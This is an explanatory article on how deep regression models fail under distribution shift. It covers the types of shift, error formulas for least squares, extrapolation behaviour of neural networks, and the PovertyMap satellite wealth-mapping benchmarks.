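# Deep regression under distribution shift: where it fails, how it is tested, and whether reweighting helps

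## Regression and the kinds of distribution shift

Regression predicts a number from data, such as a person's age from a photograph or the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Deep regression does this with a neural network, a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the known answers on a set of examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it later has to handle. Prediction errors often grow under distribution shift, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure this growth and training methods meant to prevent it. One old and widely used method is to give some training examples more weight than others.

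Predicting wealth from satellite images is a useful example because it involves nearly every kind of shift. In most African countries, at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys of household consumption or assets, so researchers train models on countries with survey data and apply them to countries without it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes a version of this task called PovertyMap. The input, x, is a satellite image of a village and its surroundings, 224 by 224 pixels with eight channels, or about 400,000 numbers. The target, y, is a single number, an index of asset wealth computed from survey answers about what households own.

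Training uses a loss to measure how bad a prediction is. If f(x) is the network's prediction, the squared loss is (f(x) − y)² and the absolute loss is |f(x) − y|. Doubling an error doubles the absolute loss but quadruples the squared loss, so a few very bad predictions can dominate training under squared loss. When villages whose images look like x differ in wealth, predicting their mean wealth minimizes the expected squared loss, while predicting their median minimizes the expected absolute loss.

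Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average estimates the risk, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as the expected loss over the whole distribution that produced the examples. The calculation uses no other distribution. A low average loss on villages in Angola is therefore evidence about the loss on other villages in Angola, but whether it is also evidence about Kenya depends on how the two countries differ.

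### Three ways for the data to change

Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution of images and wealth, that is, how often each combination occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which images occur, and p(y | x) describes how wealth varies among villages with a given image. In the other split, p(y) describes how common each level of wealth is, and p(x | y) describes what villages at that level look like. In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes between the training and test distributions while the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

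Covariate shift is a change in p(x) with p(y | x) fixed. For example, the training villages might lie mostly in dry savannah and the test villages mostly in forest, while any given image still implies the same wealth. Target shift is a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed. The test country might be richer, while villages at any given level of wealth look the same as in the training countries. Such differences in wealth can be large, with PovertyMap's country means ranging from −0.4 in one country to +0.8 in another.

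Conditional shift is a change in the relation between x and y. Koh and colleagues give the example of roofs. In Kenya and Uganda, households with metal roofs tend to be wealthier than those with thatched roofs, but in other countries metal roofs may indicate poorer homes. A network that has learned this pattern from Kenya and Uganda would get the direction of the relation wrong in those countries.

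Papers use these names differently. Target shift is also called label shift or prior shift, and conditional shift is also called concept shift. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) uses "conditional shift" in an older sense, to mean a change in p(x | y) while p(y) stays fixed. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air, uses "covariate shift" for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y | x) also changes.

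The categories are also less separate than their definitions suggest. A target shift normally changes p(y | x) too. By Bayes' rule, the new p(y | x) is proportional to the old one multiplied by p_test(y)/p_train(y). For example, if an image comes equally often from villages with wealth −0.5 and +0.5 in training, the best prediction under squared loss is 0. In a country where the +0.5 villages are three times as common relative to the −0.5 ones, the same image comes from a +0.5 village three times in four, and the best prediction is 0.25. This change has a known form, fully determined by the ratio of the two wealth distributions. A change of this kind cannot produce the reversal of the roof rule. If metal roofs are more common in rich villages than in poor ones, changing the number of rich villages cannot make a metal roof a sign of poverty.

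Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows why with a classifier for cats and dogs. If every label flips while the pictures stay the same, no method can detect the change from unlabelled pictures alone. The equivalent in wealth prediction would be a country where the images look familiar but all the wealth values are negated.

### The density ratio and a case that fits two definitions

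A useful way to describe a change in p(x) is the density ratio,

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

which is 3 for an image three times as likely in the test distribution as in training. (Training methods can use it as a weight on examples.) The same construction for target values is p_test(y)/p_train(y).

The density ratio helps with an awkward case. Suppose that an image determined wealth exactly, so that y = g(x) for some fixed function g with no noise at all. Let the test country be richer, with villages at each level of wealth looking as before. That is target shift by definition. But p(y | x) has not moved, since each image still has its one possible wealth, g(x), and the greater number of rich villages has changed p(x). So it is covariate shift as well. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes this overlap and adds that methods built for target shift are often the better choice when it occurs.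 The algebra shows why. Dividing p(x | y) p_test(y) by p(x | y) p_train(y) cancels the factor they share, which leaves

w(x) = p_test(g(x)) / p_train(g(x))

with the wealth densities on the right. A ratio over 400,000-dimensional images has collapsed into a ratio over a single number. Real images do not determine wealth, and the more noise there is in y given x, the further the two kinds of shift come apart.

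Where there is noise, causal knowledge might help in choosing which assumption to make. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), causality researchers have matched covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and target shift with predicting causes from effects. Wealth mapping fits neither case neatly, because money pays for better roofs, but a paved road may also be part of why a village is rich.

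Shifts can also combine. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studied shifts where the joint density ratio of (x, y) is a function of x times a function of y. He proved, for both regression and classification, that any sequence of covariate and target shifts has this form, and that any shift of this form is a target shift followed by a covariate shift. The roof reversal does not have this form, because a factor for each roof type and a factor for each level of wealth cannot reverse the association between them.

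The kind of shift also depends on which variables count as inputs. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, describe a model that converts readings from a cheap air-quality sensor into a carbon monoxide concentration. They split the data by date but do not include the date as an input, so p(y | x) can differ between the two sets as the seasons change and the sensor ages. If the date were an input, the split would be a covariate shift. Fries and colleagues also trace conditional shift in ecosystem data to missing inputs, such as soil properties, which nobody measures worldwide. By the same reasoning, adding the country's name to the satellite image would turn the roof problem into a covariate shift, but this would not help with a new country, whose name never occurs in training.

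### Domains and the edge of the training data

Many datasets are divided into domains, labelled sources such as countries, cameras or years. Koh and colleagues treat the training distribution as a mixture, Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is its share of the data. The test distribution is another mixture of domains with different shares. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions differ, as when a model trained mostly on cities is used on a mostly rural population. In a shift to unseen domains, or domain generalisation, no test domain occurs in training. PovertyMap combines the two, since models are tested on new countries and must do well on both urban and rural villages. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always sharp, because a test domain may occur in training but very rarely.

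The kinds of shift in this division do not correspond one-to-one with those in the earlier one. A new country may bring covariate, target and conditional shift at once. Even a change in the urban and rural shares can alter p(y | x) if some images could come from either setting and the two settings differ in wealth.

Shifts also differ in whether the test inputs stay inside the support of the training distribution, the region where training examples can occur. Tasche states this requirement as absolute continuity, meaning that any event with probability zero in training must also have probability zero at test time. If this condition fails, some test inputs have p_train(x) = 0, and the density ratio is infinite there.

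Lawal and colleagues built examples of both kinds of shift. One of their datasets records the output of a power plant along with the air temperature. For the milder shift, they assigned hours to the training set at random, with cooler hours more likely to be chosen, so that the density ratio is proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is temperature in standard deviations from its mean. An hour two standard deviations warmer than average then has a ratio about 20 times that of an average hour, which is large but finite. For the harder shift, they trained on the coolest 75% of hours and tested on the hottest 25%. The training set then has no examples from the test region, so the model's predictions there depend on how its fitted function extends beyond the training data.

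Conditional shift can occur even when test inputs stay inside the training support. Lawal and colleagues trained the sensor model on data from before December and tested it on the months after. At most 1.6% of test points fell outside the training range on any single input, but winter and ageing had changed what the readings meant. Checking one input at a time can also miss new combinations of familiar values, which is a serious limitation with images. Fries and colleagues measured the change in inputs and the change in p(y | x) separately. The change in inputs was smallest for future years at known sites, larger for new sites, and largest for the hottest sites. For water loss from land and plants, the change in p(y | x) was pronounced for future years and for the hottest sites but smaller for new sites chosen at random. A test set with less familiar inputs therefore does not necessarily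 have a larger change in p(y | x).

### How regression differs from classification

Most work on robustness to shift has used classification, where the answer is one of a fixed list of classes. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, complained that the value of the resulting methods for regression was unknown. They slightly overstated the imbalance by describing all ten WILDS datasets as classification, when PovertyMap predicts a real number.

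Regression differs from classification in that its errors vary in size. Each mistake a classifier makes lowers its accuracy by the same amount. A wealth prediction can be off by 0.05, which hardly matters, or by 1.5, and a model that extrapolates wildly can produce errors with no upper limit.

*Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed the contrast between classification and regression with two artificial tasks. The images were handwritten digits on a red, blue or green background. The colour was a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that is correlated with the target in training but not reliably at test time. The classification task was to name the digit, and the regression task was to predict the angle of a rotated "2". In training, each colour appeared mostly with certain digits or a certain range of angles, in the same proportions in both tasks. The test sets contained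 all combinations equally. In classification, the network got the unusual combinations almost entirely right or entirely wrong. In regression, the error rose smoothly as the angle moved away from the range common for that colour.

Regression also lacks natural groups. In classification, each class can be paired with an attribute to form groups such as "cow on grass" and "cow on a beach", and many robust training methods start from a list of such groups. A continuous target such as wealth has no classes to pair. Xu and colleagues cut the range of target values into bins and pair each bin with an attribute, but the analyst chooses the bin edges, and an arbitrary edge may put two villages at 0.49 and 0.51 in different groups.

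Continuous targets have an advantage, which Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) exploit in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, in that nearby values carry information about each other. If no training village has an index of exactly 1.3, a model can still learn a good deal about such a village from those at 1.2 and 1.4. But continuity also makes the ratio p_test(y)/p_train(y) an unknown function, whereas in classification it is a short list of numbers. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes the equation for recovering this function as ill-posed, which in practice means that small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer.

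### Measuring the error

Mean absolute error is the average of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| over the test examples. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Both are in the units of y, and lower is better. Root mean squared error gives more weight to large errors. For example, four errors of 1 give 1 on both measures, but errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4 give a mean absolute error of 1 and a root mean squared error of 2.

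Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It multiplies each prediction's deviation from the average prediction by the matching true value's deviation from the average true value, sums the products, and rescales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. Because r depends only on these deviations, adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change it.

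Suppose three villages have true values 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 11, 12 and 13. The deviations from the mean are −1, 0 and 1 in both lists, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Every prediction is too high by 10, so the mean absolute error is 10. A third common measure, R², compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the true average, and here it is −149.

Milder versions of this happen in practice. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, tested their model on African countries left out of its training. The squared correlation stayed above 0.65, close to the 0.68 they obtained with all countries included, but they acknowledge that the model has trouble predicting absolute wealth levels across borders. Such a model may rank villages well enough within a country and still be unfit for deciding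 which of them fall below a fixed poverty line. A good R² does not ensure that a model can do this either. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, reached an R² of 0.75 on a wealth index running from 0 to 100. When they classified neighbourhoods by whether the prediction fell below 20, they misclassified 20% of those truly below that line and 13% of those above it.

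Averages over a whole test set can hide poor performance on one group, so many benchmarks report a worst-group score, which is the performance on the domain or subgroup where the model does worst. This is the highest group value for an error measure and the lowest for correlation. PovertyMap reports the lower of the urban and rural correlations, which can be far lower than the overall correlation. Suppose three rural villages have true values 1, 2 and 3 and predictions 2, 1 and 2, while three urban areas have true values 7, 8 and 9 and predictions 8, 7 and 8. The correlation is zero within each group but about 0.95 when the groups are pooled, because the predictions separate urban from rural. The worst-group correlation reveals the failure within groups but, like any correlation, does not detect a constant offset in the predictions.

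## Why prediction error grows when inputs shift

Covariate shift does not change the relation between x and y, so it would not harm a model that had learned this relation perfectly. But training data are finite and noisy, and they determine some parts of the relation much better than others. Error grows when predictions on the test inputs depend more on the poorly determined parts. For least-squares linear regression, an exact formula gives the increase.

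### An exact formula for least squares

Suppose that y = xᵀw* + ε, where x is a list of d numbers, w* holds the true weights, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The least-squares estimate of the weights is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

so it is correct on average, and its error ŵ − w* has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. At a test input x the prediction misses xᵀw* by xᵀ(ŵ − w*), and the expected square of this miss is σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Now average over the test distribution, writing M for the test second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ]:

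expected excess error = σ² tr(M(XᵀX)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The error is called "excess" because it excludes the σ² that noise in the test values adds to any predictor's squared error.

Suppose there are two inputs, σ² = 1, and XᵀX is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). A hundred training examples would produce this matrix if the first input had a mean square of 1 and the second 0.01. The inverse is diag(0.01, 1), so the first weight has a standard error of 0.1 and the second 1. If the test inputs have the same mean squares as the training inputs, M is diag(1, 0.01) and the excess error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the two inputs swap mean squares at test time, M is diag(0.01, 1) and the excess error is 0.0001 + 1, or about 1.0.

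The excess error rises fiftyfold, even though the model is correctly specified (the true relation is linear) and the test inputs are no larger overall. It rises because the test inputs vary along an input that hardly varied in training, so its weight was poorly estimated. In-distribution, that poor estimate did little harm because the input stayed nearly constant. Including the noise, the total squared error rises from 1.02 to about 2. Reducing the excess to 0.02 again with more data of the same kind would take 5,000 examples instead of 100.

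*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) also averages over the random draw of the training inputs. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ in training and Σ* at test time, the excess error is σ² tr(Σ*Σ⁻¹)/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. Shifts do more harm when examples are scarce relative to inputs, because the denominator is smaller. With 100 examples, the denominator is 97 for two inputs and 9 for ninety. A shift can also reduce the error, as it would in the example above if the test inputs varied only along the first input, which would halve the excess error to 0.01.

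### Directions in the last layer, and SpAR

Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, rewrote the formula in terms of eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions that split up the variation in a set of inputs. Let XᵀX have eigenvectors aᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let ZᵀZ, the same matrix for the test inputs, have eigenvectors bⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ. Summed over the test inputs, the expected excess error is

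σ² Σⱼ Σᵢ (μⱼ/λᵢ) ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩²

where ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A term is large when the test inputs vary a lot along a direction in which the training inputs varied little, which Eyre and colleagues call spectral inflation. They assume that the test inputs lie in the span of the training inputs, so no test direction is wholly new.

The formula is relevant to deep networks because most of them end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, so one can treat the representations as the inputs. On PovertyMap, Eyre and colleagues found far more spectral inflation in the out-of-distribution test sets than in the in-distribution ones. When applied to representations, the formula is no longer exact, because the earlier layers learned from the same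 noisy examples. It also still assumes that y depends linearly on the representation, with the same weights, in the test distribution.

Their method, Spectral Adapted Regressor (SpAR), replaces the last layer's weights after training. It uses unlabelled test inputs and works as follows.

1. Fit ŵ by least squares to the training representations, and estimate σ² from the errors of that fit.
2. Compute the eigenvectors bⱼ of the test representations.
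3. For each bⱼ, compare two costs. Keeping the component of ŵ along bⱼ costs Varⱼ, which is the part of the sum above that belongs to bⱼ. Removing it costs Biasⱼ = ⟨w*, bⱼ⟩²μⱼ, the true signal lost. Since w* is unknown, use ŵ in its place.
4. Mark bⱼ for removal if the estimated Biasⱼ is at most c times Varⱼ.
5. Subtract from ŵ its components along all the marked directions.

If the true component along bⱼ is zero, the estimated Biasⱼ equals Varⱼ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Eyre and colleagues set c so that SpAR removes such a direction with probability 0.999, which makes c about 10.8. They proved that if Biasⱼ and Varⱼ were known exactly, removing the directions where Varⱼ is at least Biasⱼ would never do worse than leaving ŵ unchanged.

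There is no such guarantee when the errors from keeping and deleting a component are estimated, and SpAR then leans heavily towards deletion. It deletes any component whose estimate is within about 3.3 standard errors of zero. In the two-input example, the second weight has a standard error of 1. If its true value is 0.3, deleting it cuts the excess error from 1 to 0.09. If its true value is 2, deleting it raises the excess error to 4, and SpAR would still delete it about nine times out of ten. The test eigenvalue μⱼ appears in both errors and cancels when they are compared, so the amount of inflation affects how much SpAR can gain or lose but not which bⱼ it removes.

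In a synthetic test with two inputs, Eyre and colleagues gave the second input a variance of 0.00001 in training and 40 at test time. The squared error of least squares averaged 2.5 million. SpAR reduced it to about 3 when y depended almost entirely on the first input, but only to 159,000 when y depended on the second, because removing the second input's direction also removed the signal. When training and test inputs had the same distribution, SpAR left the least-squares weights unchanged.

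The gains on real data were much smaller. On PovertyMap, the worst-group correlation for ordinary training rose from 0.497 to 0.512, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across the five splits. On a task of predicting a chair's angle, with some angles missing from training, root mean squared error fell from 6.79 to 6.75. SpAR improved results for all four training methods tried on each of two image datasets, and it requires no retraining. But the small gains suggest that either spectral inflation in the last layer is not the main reason for the loss of accuracy on these tasks, or SpAR does not remove it well.

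### What random-feature theory proves about large models

The least-squares formula needs more examples than inputs, but large networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed a simplified network that can be overparameterised. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and only its last layer learns, by least squares with a penalty on large weights. They assumed Gaussian inputs and a target that is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and calculated the exact test error in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow in fixed proportion.

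As the network widens, its error peaks when there are about as many hidden units as training examples and then falls, with or without covariate shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that, beyond this peak, adding hidden units never increases the error under shift or the gap between the errors on a harder and an easier test distribution. The proof assumes that the penalty is vanishingly small and that the training and test inputs have the same overall scale. A test distribution is harder if its inputs vary relatively more along directions where the training inputs varied less. Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked this way, because each is harder in some directions and easier in others.

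Under the same conditions, they proved an exact linear relation as the width varies:

out-of-distribution error = E₀ + k × in-distribution error

where E₀ and k do not depend on the width, and k is at least 1 for shifts harder than no shift at all. If k is 2, for example, then widening the network enough to cut the in-distribution error by 0.1 cuts the out-of-distribution error by 0.2, which also narrows the gap between them by 0.1. The relation breaks down for networks with fewer hidden units than examples.

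Researchers had already seen such linear trends among image classifiers, and the theorem gives a possible explanation, derived for regression. The theorem is narrower than those observations because it compares networks that differ only in width. Two networks trained by different methods could have equal in-distribution errors and very different errors under shift without contradicting it. It also doesn't imply that the gap disappears in very wide networks.

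Practitioners usually choose the size of the penalty using validation data from the training distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that for narrow networks under hard shifts, the best penalty was far larger than the one this procedure would select. They also proved that in the limit of infinite width, the best penalty is the same for every shift that preserves the overall scale of the inputs.

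### Straight lines outside the training support

So far the true relation has been linear, and a linear model with good weight estimates can be trusted on any input. Real relations curve, and there are no training examples from which to learn their shape outside the training support. The density ratio is infinite there, and *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that error bounds based on this ratio do not apply when the training and test supports are disjoint. The network's predictions in this region depend on its architecture and training.

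Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function such a network computes is made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that predictions become nearly linear close to the training data. They proved that as an input tv moves outward along a fixed direction v, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

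In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 near x = 3, so a ReLU network that continued at that slope would predict about 6x − 9. At x = 6 this is 27 instead of 36, and at x = 12 it is 63 instead of 144. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened out at about 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. Of 15 networks trained with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, 14 gave roughly straight lines on both sides.

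ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly when the true relation is linear, but only if the training inputs are varied enough. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that with enough examples the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training support contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when some inputs were always positive in training, or when one was constant. Ordinary linear regression needs less varied inputs because it can only fit linear functions. The researchers suggest that spurious correlations do harm partly by leaving some combinations of features out of the training data.

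### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found instead, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, that predictions tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which under squared loss is the mean target value in training. A wealth model behaving this way would predict average wealth for every unfamiliar village. The researchers saw the pattern on eight datasets, but only two had continuous targets. One used skin images from patients in different countries, and the other used blurred photographs of faces to estimate age.

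Kang and colleagues explain that the weights of the later layers respond strongly only to a few directions that are common in training. Representations of unfamiliar images line up less well with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In trained networks, the accumulated biases were close to the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues measured each of these steps, though in image classifiers and models that predict rewards for classification decisions.

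Kang and colleagues also found an exception in regression. When they added impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) to the face photographs, the predicted ages moved upwards, away from the constant, and the representations grew instead of shrinking. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### What decides between the two accounts

A network's predictions cannot both keep rising linearly and stay constant on the same inputs. One difference between the two findings is how the inputs depart from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues let the input grow without limit along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues used images whose content changes while their pixel values stay in the usual range. An image with thousands of pixels can be very unfamiliar without having large pixel values, so a theorem about inputs going to infinity has little bearing on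 it.

The architecture matters too. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside a network to a standard size). They contrast such networks, when the inputs are few, with the high-dimensional networks in which predictions flatten. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected prediction bounded for every training set, whereas without normalisation some training sets make it grow without limit.

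Ziomek and colleagues tested this on a regression task about protein structure, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on larger ones. The in-distribution R² was about 0.6 with or without layer normalisation. On the larger proteins it was 0.50 with normalisation and 0.31 without, and the network without it made more extreme predictions. Normalisation also improved age estimates for people from ethnic groups absent from the training photographs. They acknowledge that bounded predictions are not always better, since the trend sometimes continues beyond the training data.

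Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw representations shrink in image networks with and without it. Input dimension probably matters too. Ziomek and colleagues note that in very high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles, so the condition they used to prove unbounded growth rarely holds.

The most direct evidence of how a network will respond to a shift is the size of the representation in its later layers. If the representation shrinks, the biases dominate the output and the prediction moves toward a constant. If it grows, the prediction continues along the trend the network has learned. The age network's representations shrank under blur and grew under impulse noise, so the architecture alone does not determine which happens. This size can be measured without any test values of y, but Kang and colleagues do not claim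 to predict which shifts will produce which behaviour.

Their finding is compatible with spectral inflation, in which test representations vary more than training ones in some directions. A representation can shrink overall and still vary more along a direction that was almost constant in training. Whether this increases prediction error depends on the last layer's weight for that direction. The exact least-squares solution can have a large weight there, fitted mostly to noise. Gradient descent from small initial weights learns slowest in these directions, so if training stops early, the weight may still be near zero and the inflation may barely affect predictions. This might be one reason why SpAR gained so little on real data.

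### What the training data cannot settle

The training data imply neither the straight line nor the constant. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) considered the choice between two functions that nearly agree on the training range. They proved that no procedure using only the training data can guarantee picking the right function with probability above Φ(√n ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of examples, ε is the root mean squared difference between the functions on the training range, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 100, ε = 0.02 and σ = 1, this limit is 54%, slightly better than guessing. It also applies to cross-validation on the training range. A few examples from just beyond that range can help much more, because the two functions start to diverge there.

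They illustrated this with sin(x), training on one period and testing on the next. A network given x had an error of 0.3% in-distribution and 156% out-of-distribution. The same network given sin x and cos x instead had an error of 0.3% on both. The new inputs repeat every period, so the test points coincide with training points and the network no longer has to extrapolate. Choosing these inputs requires knowing in advance that the function is periodic.

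Well-chosen inputs do not always prevent large errors outside the training range. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained on y = x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested for x between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of x and y had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83%. The true relation is a straight line on a log scale, but the network was not restricted to fitting straight lines.

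Other work replaces exact knowledge of the function with weaker assumptions, several of which *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function's derivatives outside the support stay within the range seen inside it, which gives upper and lower limits on the function's value. For instance, if the slope in training was always between 0 and 2 and the function equals 5 at the edge, then three units further out it lies between 5 and 11. The gap between the limits widens with distance. Engression assumes that noise is added to x before the function acts on it, so training examples near the edge carry some information about the function just past it.

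*Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) proposed WeightCaster, a method meant to need no explicit assumption of this kind. It divides the training inputs into rings around a central point and fits a small linear model in each ring. A second model learns how the weights change from one ring to the next and continues the sequence beyond the training data. On a cosine with an upward trend, WeightCaster's mean squared error outside the support was 0.35, compared with 2.37 for a standard network and 1.32 for engression. On air-quality sensor readings, the errors were 0.138, 0.228 and 0.160 respectively.

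But the rule for continuing the sequence is an assumption. In these experiments, each set of weights was a fixed matrix times the previous set. Repeated multiplication by a matrix naturally produces oscillations, which suits a cosine. Both tasks had a single input. Nzoyem also reports that WeightCaster tended to be as confident outside the training support as inside it.

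## Benchmarks built on shifts between places and over time

Theory explains how error can grow under shift, but the size of the increase depends on the data. Benchmarks measure the increase by leaving some countries, climates or months out of the training set and testing on them. The main example for image regression is PovertyMap-WILDS, the wealth-mapping task in the WILDS collection.

### PovertyMap-WILDS

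The dataset covers 19,669 locations in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Koh and colleagues adapted it from data that Yeh and colleagues collected. Seven of the eight image channels come from Landsat satellites, and the eighth records light at night. The wealth index is the first principal component of survey answers about household possessions, meaning the weighted sum of those answers that varies most. Unlike consumption, it is not measured in money, so it needs no correction for inflation or price levels.

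To protect privacy, the survey programme displaces urban locations by up to 2 km and rural ones by up to 10 km. At 30 metres per pixel, an image is only about 6.7 km across, so some rural villages may lie outside their image. This limits accuracy in rural areas whether or not the country is in the training data.

Koh and colleagues divide the countries in five different ways, which they call folds. In each fold, 13 or 14 countries supply about 10,000 images for training. Another four or five supply about 4,000 for validation, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and a further four or five supply about 4,000 for testing. The training countries also supply two smaller sets of about 1,000 images each, one for in-distribution validation and one for in-distribution testing. The main score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations, averaged over the five folds.

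The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, by ERM with squared loss. They obtained these average correlations:

| Training data | Test data | Overall | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 countries | the same countries | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 13–14 countries | unseen countries | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| all 23 countries | the countries of the row above | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

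Moving to unseen countries lowered the overall correlation by only 0.04, but the main score fell from 0.57 to 0.45.

The overall correlation is higher and falls less because it also reflects how well a model separates urban from rural locations. Average urban wealth is above zero in every country in the dataset, and average rural wealth is below zero in most. If the two groups are equally common, their average wealth differs by two within-group standard deviations, and the predictions have the same gap and spread, then a correlation of r within each group gives an overall correlation of (1 + r)/2. A fall of 0.12 in r would therefore lower the overall correlation by only 0.06.

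When Koh and colleagues removed the night-light channel, the correlation in unseen countries fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.06 in rural areas. The channel therefore helps within rural areas as well as in telling towns from villages, even though many rural areas are uniformly dark.

The first two rows of results come from different countries, but the lower scores on the unseen countries are not due to those countries being harder to map. For the third row, Koh and colleagues trained a model on the same number of images as before, but took them from all 23 countries. This model did about as well on the test countries as the original model did on the countries it had seen.

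Another explanation, more difficult to rule out, is that a model may do well in the training countries partly by memorising areas. Koh and colleagues split the images within those countries at random, so an in-distribution test image may overlap with a training image. Yeh and colleagues kept the training and test areas apart and found a much smaller drop. The model trained on all 23 countries probably had the same advantage, because its training set could include neighbours of the test villages. Part of the drop may therefore come from having no labelled villages nearby rather than from crossing a border. Koh and colleagues consider memorisation reasonable here, since it becomes more useful as surveys cover more of a country.

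The main score has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across folds, partly because some folds are harder than others. One method could beat another on every fold by less than 0.06, so a fair comparison uses the difference between their scores on each fold.

### Different tests under the same name

Several other tests use the PovertyMap data or a close variant. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called AssetWealth. It uses a single division of the countries and shrinks the images to 64 by 64 pixels, so that each pixel covers about 105 metres instead of 30. Its main score is how often a predicted interval contains the true wealth. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) also has a task called AssetWealth, with the same number of test images but 2,000 more training images. Its score is the negative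 log likelihood, which assesses the predictions and their stated uncertainty together.

In the 2026 version by Xu and colleagues, all 20 countries appear in the training set, but in very unequal numbers, with 1,521 images from Tanzania and 97 from Togo. The test set is more balanced across countries, which makes this a subpopulation shift. ERM had a mean absolute error of 0.504 overall and 0.679 in the worst country, on an index that runs from −1.1 to 2.5.

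Xu and colleagues also grouped the test images by how many training images shared both their country and their wealth range. The error was 0.256 for test images with more than 100 such matches and 0.744 for those with none. Scarcity may not be the only reason for this difference. Combinations missing from training often involve wealth levels that are unusual for the country, and a model whose predictions are biased towards a country's typical wealth would make its largest errors on those.

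The wealth task in *SustainBench* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for monitoring the UN's development goals, is similar to PovertyMap but larger. Its metric is the squared correlation in unseen countries, so a correlation of 0.78 would appear as 0.61.

| Test | Images or locations | Test countries | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | about 10,000 for training and 4,000 for testing, in each of five folds | unseen | lower of urban and rural correlation |
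| Gustafsson and colleagues | 9,797 for training, 3,963 for testing | unseen | interval coverage |
| *Bayesian Scattering* | 11,797 for training, 3,963 for testing | unseen | negative log likelihood |
| Xu and colleagues | 6,034 for training, 545 for testing | seen | mean absolute error |
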